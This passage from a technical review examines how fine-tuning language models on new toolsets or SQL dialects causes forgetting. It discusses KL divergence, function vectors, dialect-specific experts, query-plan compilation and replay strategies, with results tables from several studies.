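The KL divergence is zero if the two models give every output $y$ the same probability, and it becomes large when the trained model nearly rules out something the original often wrote. For example, if a call accepts its two arguments in either order, the original model might use each order half the time. If training shifts the split to 60–40, the KL divergence is 0.02. If all the training examples use the same order and the split becomes 99–1, it is 1.61. Both trained models are equally accurate, but the second has changed far more than the task required.

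Shenfeld and colleagues studied this in a toy version of the problem. They first trained a small network to recognise clothes and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Across roughly 500 runs for each training method, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The size of the change in the weights explained much less, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on how they measured it. In the language models, the $R^2$ for KL divergence was 0.71.

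Shenfeld and colleagues also tested directly whether the choice of training answers affects forgetting. For the toy task, they calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters, at least in a small network where many answers are correct. They also found that training steps that caused a larger KL shift on digits tended to point more directly towards a higher loss on clothes, which connects the result to the gradient formula. They say they do not know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

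Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, which gives an $R^2$ of about 0.27. This is much lower than 0.71, though the two figures are not quite comparable because 0.71 came from fitting a curve instead of a straight line.

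Their detailed results for two small models only partly fit the prediction. Reinforcement learning had both the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. But they also ran two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on the model's own initial answers and one on a larger model's answers. In four of the six combinations, the kind with the larger KL divergence caused less forgetting.

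KL values are also hard to compare across tasks. A Qwen model trained on puzzles by reinforcement learning had a KL divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. The same model fine-tuned on its own answers to knowledge questions had a KL divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points. Pooling such different tasks would weaken the correlation even if KL predicted forgetting well within each task. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but it had only six data points per model and dataset.

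KL divergence thus seems useful for telling gentle training methods from harsh ones, but much less reliable for ranking similar methods. It may also explain why toolsets without descriptions could be especially damaging. If the original model has never seen a tool's name, it will give the correct call almost no probability, so any successful training has to shift the model's output distribution a long way. No one has yet measured KL divergence across a sequence of toolsets to check this.

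### Is the old skill erased, or just no longer triggered?

A model could fail on an old toolset because it has lost its knowledge of the tools, or because a request no longer triggers that knowledge. Qiu and colleagues' experiment points mainly to the second cause at first, since supplying the names of the right skills restored most of the score. Two studies of other tasks give more detail.

In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the signal inside a model that represents which task it is doing. They gave the model a few worked examples with shuffled answers, which usually made it fail. Then they replaced the output of one attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text, with its average output on correct examples. They measured how much this raised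 the probability of the right answer. To get the task's function vector, they added up the average outputs of the ten most influential heads.

They then fine-tuned four models of 7B to 13B parameters on sequences of ordinary language tasks. When a model had got worse at HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, adding the original function vector back to its internal activity raised its score by an average of 7.3 points in one experiment. Subtracting the newest task's vector also helped, in one case raising the score from 39.5 to 49.1. Neither intervention changed any weights, so the model must have kept some of the ability it had stopped using.

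Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them is a little too strong. They tried adding the vector at five layers and reported the best result, and some of the loss may have been erasure that no vector could reverse.

They also found that models forgot more when the old and new tasks had less similar function vectors. This is compatible with the idea that similar requests are the hardest case, because two requests can look alike and still require different functions, as with `get_weather` and `fetch_forecast`.

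Zheng, Cai and colleagues ran a cleaner test with invented biographies in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). A model learned facts about 100,000 people, such as their birthdays and universities, and then learned to answer questions about them. When it began training on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. During those steps, the weight changes that would have reduced the loss on the old questions were opposed to those that would have reduced it on the new ones, as in the two-weight example above.

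To check whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it still recovered to 96% after all the training on new people. The retraining questions contained none of the tested facts, so the model must have kept those facts in its weights. It had lost the ability to use them to answer questions, which Zheng and colleagues call task alignment. They trace this loss largely to the model's lowest layers, whereas *A Deafening Silence* locates forgetting in the output embeddings, at the other end of the model. The two studies used very different data, and there is no comparable result for tools.

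Quick recovery after retraining is weaker evidence that a model still knew a tool if the retraining examples teach what the test measures. Suppose developers retrain a model on half of the old requests for `get_weather` and test it on the rest. The retraining examples contain the tool's name and arguments, so even a model that had never known the tool would improve. If the retrained model recovers faster than a model learning the tool for the first time, it has retained something useful, but that could be only the general format of a call.

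A better test would be to retrain the model on six of the twelve old tools and test it on the other six, without descriptions in the prompt. If it could again write the names and arguments of tools missing from the retraining data, it must have kept that knowledge. The researchers would also need to give the same retraining to a model that had never learned the twelve tools, in case some names are easy to guess. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might still have the knowledge but need a different trigger to use it.

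If the model still knows the old calls but doesn't trigger them, a short round of retraining or a list of names in the prompt may be enough to restore them, while erased arguments have to be taught again. Both kinds of forgetting can happen in a single run. Qiu and colleagues' model at first only failed to choose the right skills, and later lost part of the skills too.

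## Does training on one SQL dialect harm the others?

Training a model on one SQL dialect usually improves its queries in other dialects too, though not as much as in the dialect it was trained on. Only one result below looks like real damage to another dialect, and there is no score from before training to compare it with. Most of the evidence comes from models trained on one dialect, or on several at once, and then tested on others. The studies that trained models in sequence moved from one database to the next within a single dialect.

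### One question in three dialects

Suppose a shop records its sales in a table called `order`, and someone asks for the three latest orders and the month of each. The query could look like this:

```sql
-- MySQL
SELECT id, DATE_FORMAT(placed_on, '%Y-%m')
FROM `order` ORDER BY placed_on DESC LIMIT 3;

-- PostgreSQL
SELECT id, TO_CHAR(placed_on, 'YYYY-MM')
FROM "order" ORDER BY placed_on DESC LIMIT 3;

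-- Oracle
SELECT id, TO_CHAR(placed_on, 'YYYY-MM')
FROM "order" ORDER BY placed_on DESC FETCH FIRST 3 ROWS ONLY;
```

All three queries have the same logic. MySQL formats dates with its own function and its own pattern for year and month. The table's name, `ORDER`, is also an SQL keyword, so it needs backticks in MySQL and double quotes in the other two. Oracle has no `LIMIT` and uses `FETCH FIRST` instead.

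Most of these mistakes cause an error message, but some do not. If one order has no date, PostgreSQL and Oracle put it at the top of this list, while MySQL puts it at the bottom. A model that writes a PostgreSQL query as if it were for MySQL can therefore produce one that runs but returns the wrong three orders.

In a typical test, the prompt contains the question, the database's tables and columns, and the name of the dialect, but doesn't explain the dialect's functions or rules. The model has to recall those from its weights, so the setting lies between the two kinds of tool use described earlier, with and without descriptions in the prompt.

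### Models start out better at some dialects

In *UNIQL*, Gao, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured how well 13 models write 16 SQL dialects without extra training. They took 1,534 questions from BIRD, a benchmark written for SQLite, copied its databases into 15 other database systems and translated the reference queries. They scored the models by execution accuracy, the share of queries that return the same result as the reference query. Most of the scores below use some version of this measure.

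Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best average, 54.6%, but its scores ranged from 63.8% on Oracle to 37.7% on Teradata. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it on SQLite, at 59.8%, but scored only 34.3% on Oracle, so a dialect that is easy for one model can be hard for another. Gao and colleagues suggest that models do well on dialects with many public documents and examples, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data.

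Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered only 20.1% of the questions correctly in all 16 dialects. Of the questions it got right in SQLite, it got 33.7% right in all 15 other dialects. The second measure is strict, because failing in any one of the 15 excludes a question, and the low Teradata score alone would cap the percentage at 63%.

Newer models probably score higher overall, but they still do better on some dialects than others. In *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap*, Royer, Oester and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on the same BIRD questions. It scored 67.3% on SQLite and 58.0% on ClickHouse, a system for analysing large datasets. A gap between two dialects after fine-tuning may therefore have existed before the fine-tuning.

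### Is a lower score on the other dialect forgetting?

*ExeSQL* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of training on different dialects. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite queries from Spider, another SQLite benchmark, for PostgreSQL and MySQL. They ran each rewritten query on a real database and corrected the ones that failed. Then they trained one model on the PostgreSQL version, one on the MySQL version and one on both. The table shows execution accuracy.

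| Training data | Tested on PostgreSQL | Tested on MySQL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL only | 74.94% | 58.30% | 66.62% |
| MySQL only | 59.94% | 74.96% | 67.45% |
| Both | 72.15% | 68.61% | 70.38% |

Each single-dialect model scored 15 to 17 points lower on the dialect it was not trained on. The model trained on both had the best average, but it scored 2.8 points lower on PostgreSQL and 6.4 points lower on MySQL than the model trained only on that dialect. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest the pattern is related to forgetting.

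No model in this experiment was trained on one dialect and then another. The mixed model was trained on both together, so its lower peak scores are an effect of joint training. The comparison also leaves out the original model, so it can't show whether the single-dialect models got worse at the other dialect during fine-tuning or were already weak at it.

The paper's main experiment provides a likely baseline. Before ExeSQL's training, its base model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, scored 37.3% on the PostgreSQL version of Spider and 49.6% on the MySQL version. If the dialect comparison used the same model and test, training on MySQL raised PostgreSQL accuracy by about 23 points, and training on PostgreSQL raised MySQL accuracy by about 9. That would be partial transfer rather than forgetting. However, the description of the comparison doesn't name the starting model. The two set-ups may also differ,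 because the fully trained ExeSQL scored only 69.9% on PostgreSQL in the main experiment, less than the PostgreSQL specialist in the dialect comparison.

Royer and colleagues provide the missing before-and-after measurement, though for a different model. They fine-tuned Ministral-3-8B on a million examples with SQLite queries and tested it on four dialects of BIRD:

| Ministral-3-8B | SQLite | PostgreSQL | MySQL | ClickHouse |
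|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.3% | 49.7% | 49.9% | 38.4% |
| After fine-tuning on SQLite | 61.2% | 52.4% | 57.4% | 50.3% |

Accuracy rose on every dialect, and by more on ClickHouse than on SQLite itself. PostgreSQL improved by 2.7 points, but SQLite improved by more, so the gap between them grew to 8.8 points. The final scores alone could make it look as if training had harmed PostgreSQL.

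A model trained on SQLite examples can score higher overall even if it forgets some PostgreSQL functions, because much of what it learns applies to every dialect, such as choosing the right tables and joining them correctly. To check for such losses, researchers would have to score the queries that need dialect-specific syntax separately, before and after training.

A test of such queries produced the one result that suggests serious damage. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dial*, ran the published MySQL version of ExeSQL on their own benchmark of 2,218 questions whose queries fail on at least one of six database systems. 84.4% of the model's queries ran without error on MySQL, and 80.1% did on PostgreSQL. On Oracle, only 5.5% ran, and 3.7% returned the right answer.

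They attribute the collapse to overfitting on MySQL. A few syntax habits might account for most of it. Oracle's lack of `LIMIT` can't be the whole explanation, because SQL Server doesn't accept `LIMIT` either and 54.4% of the queries ran there. Oracle also rejects `AS` before a table alias, as in `FROM movies AS T2`, which Spider's queries use constantly. A model that always writes it would fail on Oracle even if it interpreted the question correctly.

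This may be real forgetting, because DeepSeek-Coder scored 50.8% on an Oracle version of Spider before fine-tuning. But many Spider queries run in any dialect, and the newer benchmark deliberately excludes such queries. Without the original model's score on the newer benchmark, we can't tell how well it could write Oracle queries before it was fine-tuned on MySQL.

### Separate experts for each dialect

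Even when a model is trained on several dialects together, it can carry patterns from one into another. *MoMQ* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Cypher and nGQL, two query languages for graph databases. A model trained on both, along with MySQL and PostgreSQL, answered an nGQL question with `MATCH`, which usually opens a Cypher query, while the reference answer began with `GO FROM`.

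Their system, MoMQ, gives each dialect its own part of the model. It freezes most of the original weights and adds many small LoRA modules, called experts, to each layer. Each of the four dialects has a group of eight experts, and two more experts are shared by all. For every token, the model goes through the following steps:

1. A dialect router decides how much each dialect's group should contribute.
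2. Within each group, a second router picks the two most relevant of the eight experts.
3. The model adds the outputs of these experts and the shared ones to that of the frozen layer.

The dialect router has to learn which group to favour, so training penalises it for straying from the correct dialect. The target isn't all-or-nothing, though. If $y$ is 1 for the correct dialect and 0 for the others, the router aims for

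$$\tilde{y} = (1-\epsilon)\,y + \frac{\epsilon}{M},$$

where $M$ is the number of dialects. With four dialects and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the correct group gets a target of 0.925 and each of the others 0.025. That lets words such as `ORDER BY`, which several dialects share, pass some of their training on to the other groups.

Another penalty keeps the second router from sending everything to a few favourites and leaving the rest untrained. For a group of $N$ experts it is

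$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the tokens and $P_i$ is its average probability from the router. With eight experts, the penalty is 1 if they share the work evenly and 4 if the same two always split it.

Lin, Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen models on 3,000 examples per dialect. They compared MoMQ with ordinary LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which updates all the original weights. The table gives the average execution accuracy over the four dialects, from three runs each.

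| Model | Four models, one per dialect (full fine-tuning) | One model for all four (full fine-tuning) | One model for all four (LoRA) | MoMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 20.8% | 29.2% | 33.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 45.8% | 46.4% | 43.5% | 49.2% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 36.3% | 39.4% | 40.3% | 45.8% |

MoMQ had the best average for every model, 2.3 to 5.5 points ahead of the next best method. On the 7B model, removing the shared experts lowered the score by only 0.6 points. Replacing the soft targets with strict separation lowered it by another 1.5, and assigning tokens to the groups at random lowered it by a further 2.3. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the dialects apart, with a smaller gain from letting them share experts.

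The advantage over LoRA may be partly due to the learning rate. The paper gives a rate of $10^{-6}$ for every method, a hundred times lower than Royer and colleagues used for LoRA, so the LoRA models may not have trained enough.

The two columns for full fine-tuning seem to contradict ExeSQL, where a specialist beat the mixed model on its own dialect both times. Here, the mixed model beat the specialist in 9 of 12 comparisons. The training questions may explain the difference. ExeSQL's two versions of Spider came from the same original queries, so mixing them mostly added a second way to write an answer the model had already seen. MoMQ's examples for each dialect came largely from different datasets, so mixing them gave the model more questions to learn from. When data is scarce, the benefit of those extra questions can outweigh interference between the dialects.

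Averaging a specialist's scores over all dialects understates its practical value, because an application usually knows which database it is connected to and could load the matching model. ExeSQL's two specialists, each used on its own dialect, would average 74.95%, compared with 70.38% for the mixed model. This requires a separate model, or at least a separate set of added weights, for each dialect.

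MoMQ was trained on all four of its dialects together, so it doesn't show what would happen if a fifth were added later. Developers could add a new group of experts and freeze the old ones, but the dialect router and the shared experts would still have to adapt, which could affect performance on the older dialects.

### Taking the dialect out of the weights

Another option is to have the model work out what to ask the database and let software handle the dialect's syntax. In Dialect-SQL, a 2025 system by Shi and colleagues, the model writes an intermediate form that software translates into the target dialect. In the tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, its accuracy varied unusually little across the six database systems, staying between 39% and 44%.

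Their own system, Dial, keeps dialect knowledge in an external reference built from the database manuals. A language model first breaks the question into steps in plain English, such as filtering rows or adding up amounts. Dial marks the steps that depend on the dialect and looks up the right functions for them. The model then writes the query, and Dial runs it. If the database returns an error, Dial uses the message to find a repair rule, checks that the repaired query still follows the original steps, and adds successful repairs to the reference.

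Dial never changes the language model's weights, so adding a dialect can't make the model forget an old one. With Qwen-3-Max as the model, Dial got between 51.7% and 59.0% of the answers right on each database system. On Oracle, 99.2% of its queries ran and 53.4% were correct.

With Dial's repair loop switched off, also removing the function reference raised accuracy from 43.2% to 45.9% on PostgreSQL and from 44.5% to 46.7% on SQL Server, and made almost no difference on Oracle. Giving the model the right functions to read therefore does not explain Dial's gains on its own. The reference may help mainly because the repair loop uses it, but the experiments did not test the loop without the reference. Dial is also slow, at about 28 seconds per question, and every system in the benchmark received a list of the tables and columns it needed.

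Royer and colleagues instead train the model to write a query plan, a tree of operations such as "read this table", "keep these rows" and "sort by date". A rule-based compiler then turns the plan into SQL for the chosen database. For the `order` example, the model would write one plan, and the compiler would supply `DATE_FORMAT` or `TO_CHAR`, add the right quotation marks and set where missing dates sort.

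Two copies of Ministral-3-8B were trained with the same questions, settings and computing budget, one to write SQLite and the other to write plans. Before training, only about 16% of the model's plans were correct on any dialect. After training, the plan version scored 64.5% on SQLite, 64.2% on PostgreSQL, 65.2% on MySQL and 63.5% on ClickHouse. The SQLite version's scores ranged from 61.2% on SQLite to 50.3% on ClickHouse.

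On the easier Spider questions, the plan version was slightly worse on SQLite (84.1% against 85.3%) and 3 to 5 points better on the other three dialects. Plans averaged 227 tokens, compared with 58 for SQL queries. Including its reasoning, the model wrote about five times as much for a plan as for a query. Royer and colleagues estimate that an engineer can add support for another database in about a day, without retraining.

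This is good evidence that plans make a model more portable than training on SQLite alone does. It doesn't establish that plans beat training on SQL in all four dialects, because the comparison didn't include a model trained that way. A developer might also get much of the benefit more simply, by letting the model write SQLite and translating the result. The researchers' software converts SQLite queries into plans and then into other dialects, and 94% to 97% of the benchmark's reference queries still gave the right answer after conversion.

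In a closely related test, Zhang, Xu and colleagues had Agentar-Scale-SQL, an existing system, write queries in SQLite, then converted them with the rule-based translator SQLGlot. On four of the five other databases, this was more accurate than having the system write the target dialect directly. Accuracy rose by about 10 points on MySQL and SQL Server but only about 1 on PostgreSQL and Oracle, and it fell by 1 on DuckDB.

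### Training on one database after another

When a company adds a database that uses the same SQL dialect, the model must handle new tables and new kinds of question in a language it has already been trained on. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Learn from Yesterday*. They split the Spider dataset into ten groups of databases and trained a model on one group after another. Most groups had fewer than 500 labelled examples.

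| Training method | Final average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on each group in turn | 47.5% | −11.3 points |
| The same, with replay | 50.1% | −3.2 points |
| SFNet, their method | 56.0% | −1.0 points |
| Joint training | 62.9% | +5.2 points |

Simple fine-tuning lost 11.3 points on average, far less than the total collapses in the tool experiments. On WikiSQL, a benchmark of simpler questions about single tables, it lost only 1.5. The model received the table and column names as input and built each query from a fixed grammar, so it could not forget the names or the basic format, only how to combine them. This fits the idea that tool descriptions in the prompt would reduce forgetting, although the model was much smaller and older than today's language models.

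The positive score for joint training shows that training on later databases can improve answers about earlier ones. A model trained sequentially without old data misses that improvement, on top of whatever it forgets.

SFNet trains two copies of the model on each new group. The "teacher" copy is trained to do well on the new databases, even if it forgets the old ones. It writes queries for unlabelled questions, which serve as extra training data for the "student" copy. The student also trains on stored examples from earlier groups, and becomes the starting point for the next round. The store can hold up to 30% as many examples as each group's training set, a larger share than in most of the tool experiments. SFNet's lead over plain replay isn't due to better memory alone, because SFNet also used the unlabelled questions and plain replay did not.

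Sometimes a company can't keep old examples, for instance because they contain customer data. LECSP, the method in *Filling Memory Gaps* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), stores only query skeletons, in which markers replace the names and values. The `order` query would become something like `SELECT [COL] FROM [TAB] ORDER BY [COL] DESC LIMIT [VAL]`. When a new database arrives, LECSP finds skeletons that earlier databases needed and the new one lacks. A large language model then uses those skeletons to write new questions and queries for the new database's tables. The smaller model trains on these examples with a KL divergence penalty that keeps its outputs on them close to those of its previous version.

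They report gains of up to 8.8% over earlier methods, including some that replay real data, and up to 11.4% when the groups arrive in random order instead of starting with the largest.

Skeletons would be harder to use for a change of dialect, because LECSP keeps only the invented queries that run on the new database. If a company moved from MySQL to PostgreSQL, that filter would discard the MySQL syntax that the model was at risk of forgetting. To test those queries, the method would need a working copy of the old database system.

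C3, a method from 2023, freezes the main model and learns a small set of prompt weights for each group of databases, which protects performance on earlier groups. Liu, Zhang and colleagues object, among other things, that this is unrealistic because it requires knowing which group a question belongs to. That is rarely a problem with dialects, since the application must already specify which database will run the query.

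## Does mixing toolsets or replaying old examples prevent forgetting?

Mixing old examples into the new training data prevents most forgetting in most experiments, but nobody has tested this over a long series of real toolsets. Most of the evidence below comes from models that learned many toolsets at once or learned ordinary language tasks in sequence. Only two of these studies trained a model on one toolset after another: *TInR*, which gives each tool its own token, and the 50-API experiment by Wang and colleagues.

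### How old and new examples are combined

Joint training starts from the original model. Developers shuffle together the examples for every toolset, so each batch (the group of examples used for one weight update) contains calls to both old and new tools. Replay starts from the model that has already learned the old toolsets. It requires stored examples from those toolsets, each with the user's request, the correct call, and any tool descriptions or earlier results that were in the prompt.

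Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the combined loss as

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old examples count. In most of their experiments, they used separate batches for the two terms. To save time, they also tried putting old and new examples in the same batch and computing a single average loss. The make-up of the batch then does the work of $\lambda$. If a fraction $r$ of the batch is old, the average loss is $(1-r)L_{\text{new}} + rL_{\text{old}}$, which weights the two terms in the same proportion as $\lambda = r/(1-r)$. A batch of 64 with 16 old examples has $r = 1/4$, so $\lambda = 1/3$.

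Replay works best when it is most frequent early in training on a new task. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6B model on 15 language tasks in sequence and tracked its loss on the earlier ones. That loss rose about seven times as fast during the first 60 steps on a new task as between steps 240 and 300. Replaying old examples often at first and then less and less often gave a final average score of 42.5. Spacing the same amount of replay evenly gave 40.9, and starting slowly and speeding up gave 37.2.

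No formula gives the right amount of replay, so researchers test several amounts. When Feng and colleagues stored 2% of each old task's examples, the final score was 42.5. It rose to 43.5 with 5%, 43.9 with 10% and 46.4 with 50%, while joint training reached about 48. The first few examples helped the most, but even half of the old data didn't quite match joint training.

Too much replay can hinder learning. Marek and colleagues trained very small models mainly on English and then taught them Spanish. A model with spare capacity could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had already trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could not. With a high $\lambda$, these heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish.

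Tool experiments show a milder version of this drawback. In the 50-API experiment by Wang and colleagues, replay lowered accuracy on the newest batch by 1.5 to 3.6 points, and ExeSQL's mixed-dialect model scored below each specialist on that specialist's dialect. A developer who needs only the newest toolset therefore has a reason to skip replay. If the old tools are still in use, losing a few points on the newest ones is much better than letting accuracy on the old ones fall to zero.

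### What it costs as tools accumulate

Suppose a model has been trained on 50 APIs, with 140 examples each, and developers want to add 10 more. Joint training on all 60 APIs uses $60 \times 140 = 8{,}400$ examples. Replaying 10% of the old data uses 1,400 new examples and 700 old ones, or 2,100 in total. The table extends this example, adding 10 APIs at a time.

| | Joint training | 10% replay |
|---|---|---|
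| Adding 10 APIs to 50 | 8,400 | 2,100 |
| Adding 10 APIs to 100 | 15,400 | 2,800 |
| Adding 10 APIs to 140 | 21,000 | 3,360 |
| Total for all ten rounds, from 50 to 150 APIs | 147,000 | 27,300 |

Rounds of joint training and replay both keep growing, but each API already learned adds 140 examples to a round of joint training and only 14 to a round of replay. Once a model knows more than 100 APIs, most of each replay round consists of old examples. Developers could cap the store of old examples at 700 to keep every round at 2,100, but the number for each old API would then fall from 14 at first to five by the time the model knew 140 APIs.

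Replay saves little training at this scale. With batches of 64 and one pass through the data, 8,400 examples take about 131 weight updates and 2,100 take about 33. Joint training is therefore the safer choice if the old examples are still available. Replay makes more sense when the model is large, the examples are long, or new tools arrive every week.

### When the old examples are missing or out of date

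If developers no longer have the old examples, the model may be able to generate replacements. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on four tasks in sequence, including adding numbers and sorting digits. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the old tasks. Replaying these examples preserved the old skills completely, whereas the model lost them under ordinary training.

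A chat model is harder to use this way because its developers usually train it to write answers, not user requests. In one experiment, researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its original training data, including a medical abstract and Python code. They then taught it Verilog, a chip-design language, with a KL divergence penalty that kept its predictions on those passages close to the original model's. Its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

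This would probably do little for a company's private API, because random passages would rarely contain calls to it. Developers would have to prompt the model for such calls and check them. The generated examples could also repeat private details that the model memorised.

Even when developers still have the old examples, the tools may have changed. If a supplier has renamed an argument from `city` to `location`, replaying old calls teaches the model to make calls that now fail. Without a tool description in the prompt, the old calls also contradict the new ones. Including the old description in each stored prompt should reduce the harm, because the example then still teaches the model to follow the description it is given.

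Even models that have learned a fixed set of tools are prone to this kind of mistake. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on map searches and calculations, then altered the tools. In one test, a tool kept its name and arguments but multiplied a value by 0.1 instead of 0.5. They found that supervised fine-tuning made the model rely on memorised names and on call sequences from training. Replaying outdated calls would strengthen that reliance.

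Developers can automatically correct a renamed argument in the stored examples, and they can delete calls to tools that no longer exist. Changes in a tool's behaviour are harder to catch, because the old call may still run and return a wrong answer.

### A multi-task pipeline: IBM's Granite

Joint training can mix different exercises as well as different toolsets. Abdelaziz, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Granite-Function Calling Model*, describe how IBM trained a 20B model on seven tasks:

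- **Nested calls:** the result of one call becomes an argument of the next.
- **Chained calls:** the model makes several calls in order.
- **Parallel calls:** it calls the same tool several times with different arguments.
- **Next-best function:** given the calls so far, it names the next tool.
- **Name detection:** it lists the tools a request needs, without arguments.
- **Argument detection:** it finds the arguments and their values in the request.
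- **Response generation:** it answers the user in ordinary language.

One conversation can supply examples for several tasks. If a user wants to find a hairdresser, check the weather and book an appointment, the model can practise writing all three calls, naming the three tools, or choosing the third after seeing the first two. The researchers converted six datasets to the same call format and added an instruction for each task.

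They weight the training mix at two levels, first by task and then by dataset within each task. In their illustration, chained calls have a weight of 3 and next-best function has a weight of 5, so a mix of 2,400 examples would contain 900 of the first and 1,500 of the second. The two chained-call datasets have weights of 2 and 3, which would split the 900 into 360 and 540. The two next-best-function datasets have weights of 2 and 1, which would split the 1,500 into 1,000 and 500. This weighting stops a large dataset from crowding out a small one. They trained the model on the real mix of 142,000 examples for three passes, using a form of LoRA.

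Granite was not trained on any of the test datasets, and the prompts listed the available tools. On the Berkeley leaderboard in June 2024, Granite scored 84.71%, fourth overall and level with the best openly licensed rival. On four other tests of naming the right tools, it averaged 0.74 out of 1, ahead of the next best open model at 0.66. When it also had to supply the arguments, it scored 0.87 for names and 0.59 for arguments, slightly behind a 35B model with 0.88 and 0.62.

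These are good results for unfamiliar tools, but the researchers compared Granite with other companies' models and not with a version of Granite trained without the seven-way split. The mix of tasks may have helped less than the data or the base model. The researchers also never trained Granite on another toolset afterwards.

### Does a broad start protect the model later?

Later projects cover far more tools. *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) used 495 servers offering over 2,000 real tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. After fine-tuning on 119,300 examples, three Qwen2.5 models improved on the Berkeley leaderboard: the 7B model by 3.2 points, the 14B by 7.4 and the 32B by 8.7.

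Broad training also lowered some scores. The 7B model's score fell from 84.19% to 78.52% on one set of single-turn requests, and from 16.7% to 10.5% on simulated customer service for a telecoms company.

The researchers also built up the 14B model's training data in stages, which shows how the mix affects its scores. The last two columns give scores on simulated customer-service conversations.

| Training data | Berkeley leaderboard | Airline | Retail |
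|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.69% | 17.25% | 44.46% |
| Single-turn requests | 60.16% | 15.50% | 36.95% |
| Plus requests that no available tool can answer | 64.74% | 16.75% | 41.63% |
| Plus more varied requests | 64.56% | 17.25% | 43.70% |
| Plus multi-turn conversations | 65.09% | 22.00% | 48.48% |

Training only on single-turn requests improved the leaderboard score but made the model worse at conversations. The broader mix more than reversed that loss. Each row also has more training data than the one above it, so variety may not be the only reason for the improvement.

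*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, by Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026), examined the effects of app variety and task quantity separately. The team generated 64 artificial apps with 10,472 APIs and trained 849 models on different selections. With 512 tasks or fewer, models did best when the tasks all came from eight apps. With 4,096 or more, spreading the same number of tasks over all 64 apps was clearly better. The test apps were different from the training apps, so these results measure how well the models handled new tools.

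Adding more variety to training eventually brings smaller gains. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from zero to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests from 18.4% to 38.5%, but the gains slowed after 500 environments. Broad training is now common practice. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training tasks that draw on 1,107 tools, with about 62 available in each task.

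These studies show that broad training gives a model a better start, but none of them then added another toolset and retested the model on the earlier ones. There is some evidence that a good start is not enough. Szot and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5 models, which could already use tools, on an existing NVIDIA dataset of tool calls, and the models got worse in five of eight comparisons. On AppWorld, a test with everyday apps, the 9B model's score fell from 26.4% to 20.8%. Some of that loss may come from switching to a different call format, but the original model's general skills clearly did not prevent it.

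Training on many tools probably helps preserve the general skill of reading tool descriptions more than knowledge of particular tools. If later training includes no old examples, its loss has no term for the old tools, however many there were. A direct test would train one model on 50 tools and another on 2,000 that include the same 50, teach both the same new toolset, and compare how much each forgets about the original 50.

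### Fifty old examples for hundreds of tools

The *TInR* experiment is closer to that problem. Xu and colleagues split their 765 test requests into groups of 398 and 367 and trained the model on the tools for one group, then the other. During the second round, they mixed in 50 examples from the first. Accuracy on the old tools fell 2.3 points to 58.29%, or nine fewer correct calls. Accuracy on the new tools rose from 15.53% to 59.12% according to the paper's text, or 60.52% according to its results table.

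The standard version of the model, trained on all the tools together, scored 61.31% on the same 765 requests. If we use the lower figure for the new tools, the model trained in two rounds scored about 58.7% overall, which is roughly 20 fewer correct calls.

Fifty examples could have covered only a small part of the old tools, since the full training set had 2,467 tools for 2,552 requests. If replay protected the rest, it must have preserved the model's general ability to use its stored knowledge, not just its knowledge of the replayed tools. That would fit the result with invented biographies, where retraining on half of the old questions restored the answers to the other half. This remains uncertain because there was no comparison without replay.

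The researchers also had GPT-5 change the names or descriptions of tools and arguments in the test set. Accuracy fell only from 61.31% to 58.25%. They credit a two-step design in which the model picks a tool's token, then reads the tool's documentation before filling in the arguments. This is encouraging for small updates, but a model that had to recall every argument from its weights might do much worse. The researchers accept that larger changes would need more training.

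### Replaying the model's own answers

Ordinary replay uses the original reference answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep the old prompts but replace those answers with the model's own. After each task, the method works as follows:

1. The current model writes one answer to each stored prompt from the earlier tasks.
2. A scoring rule compares each answer with the reference, using the same measure as the task's final test.
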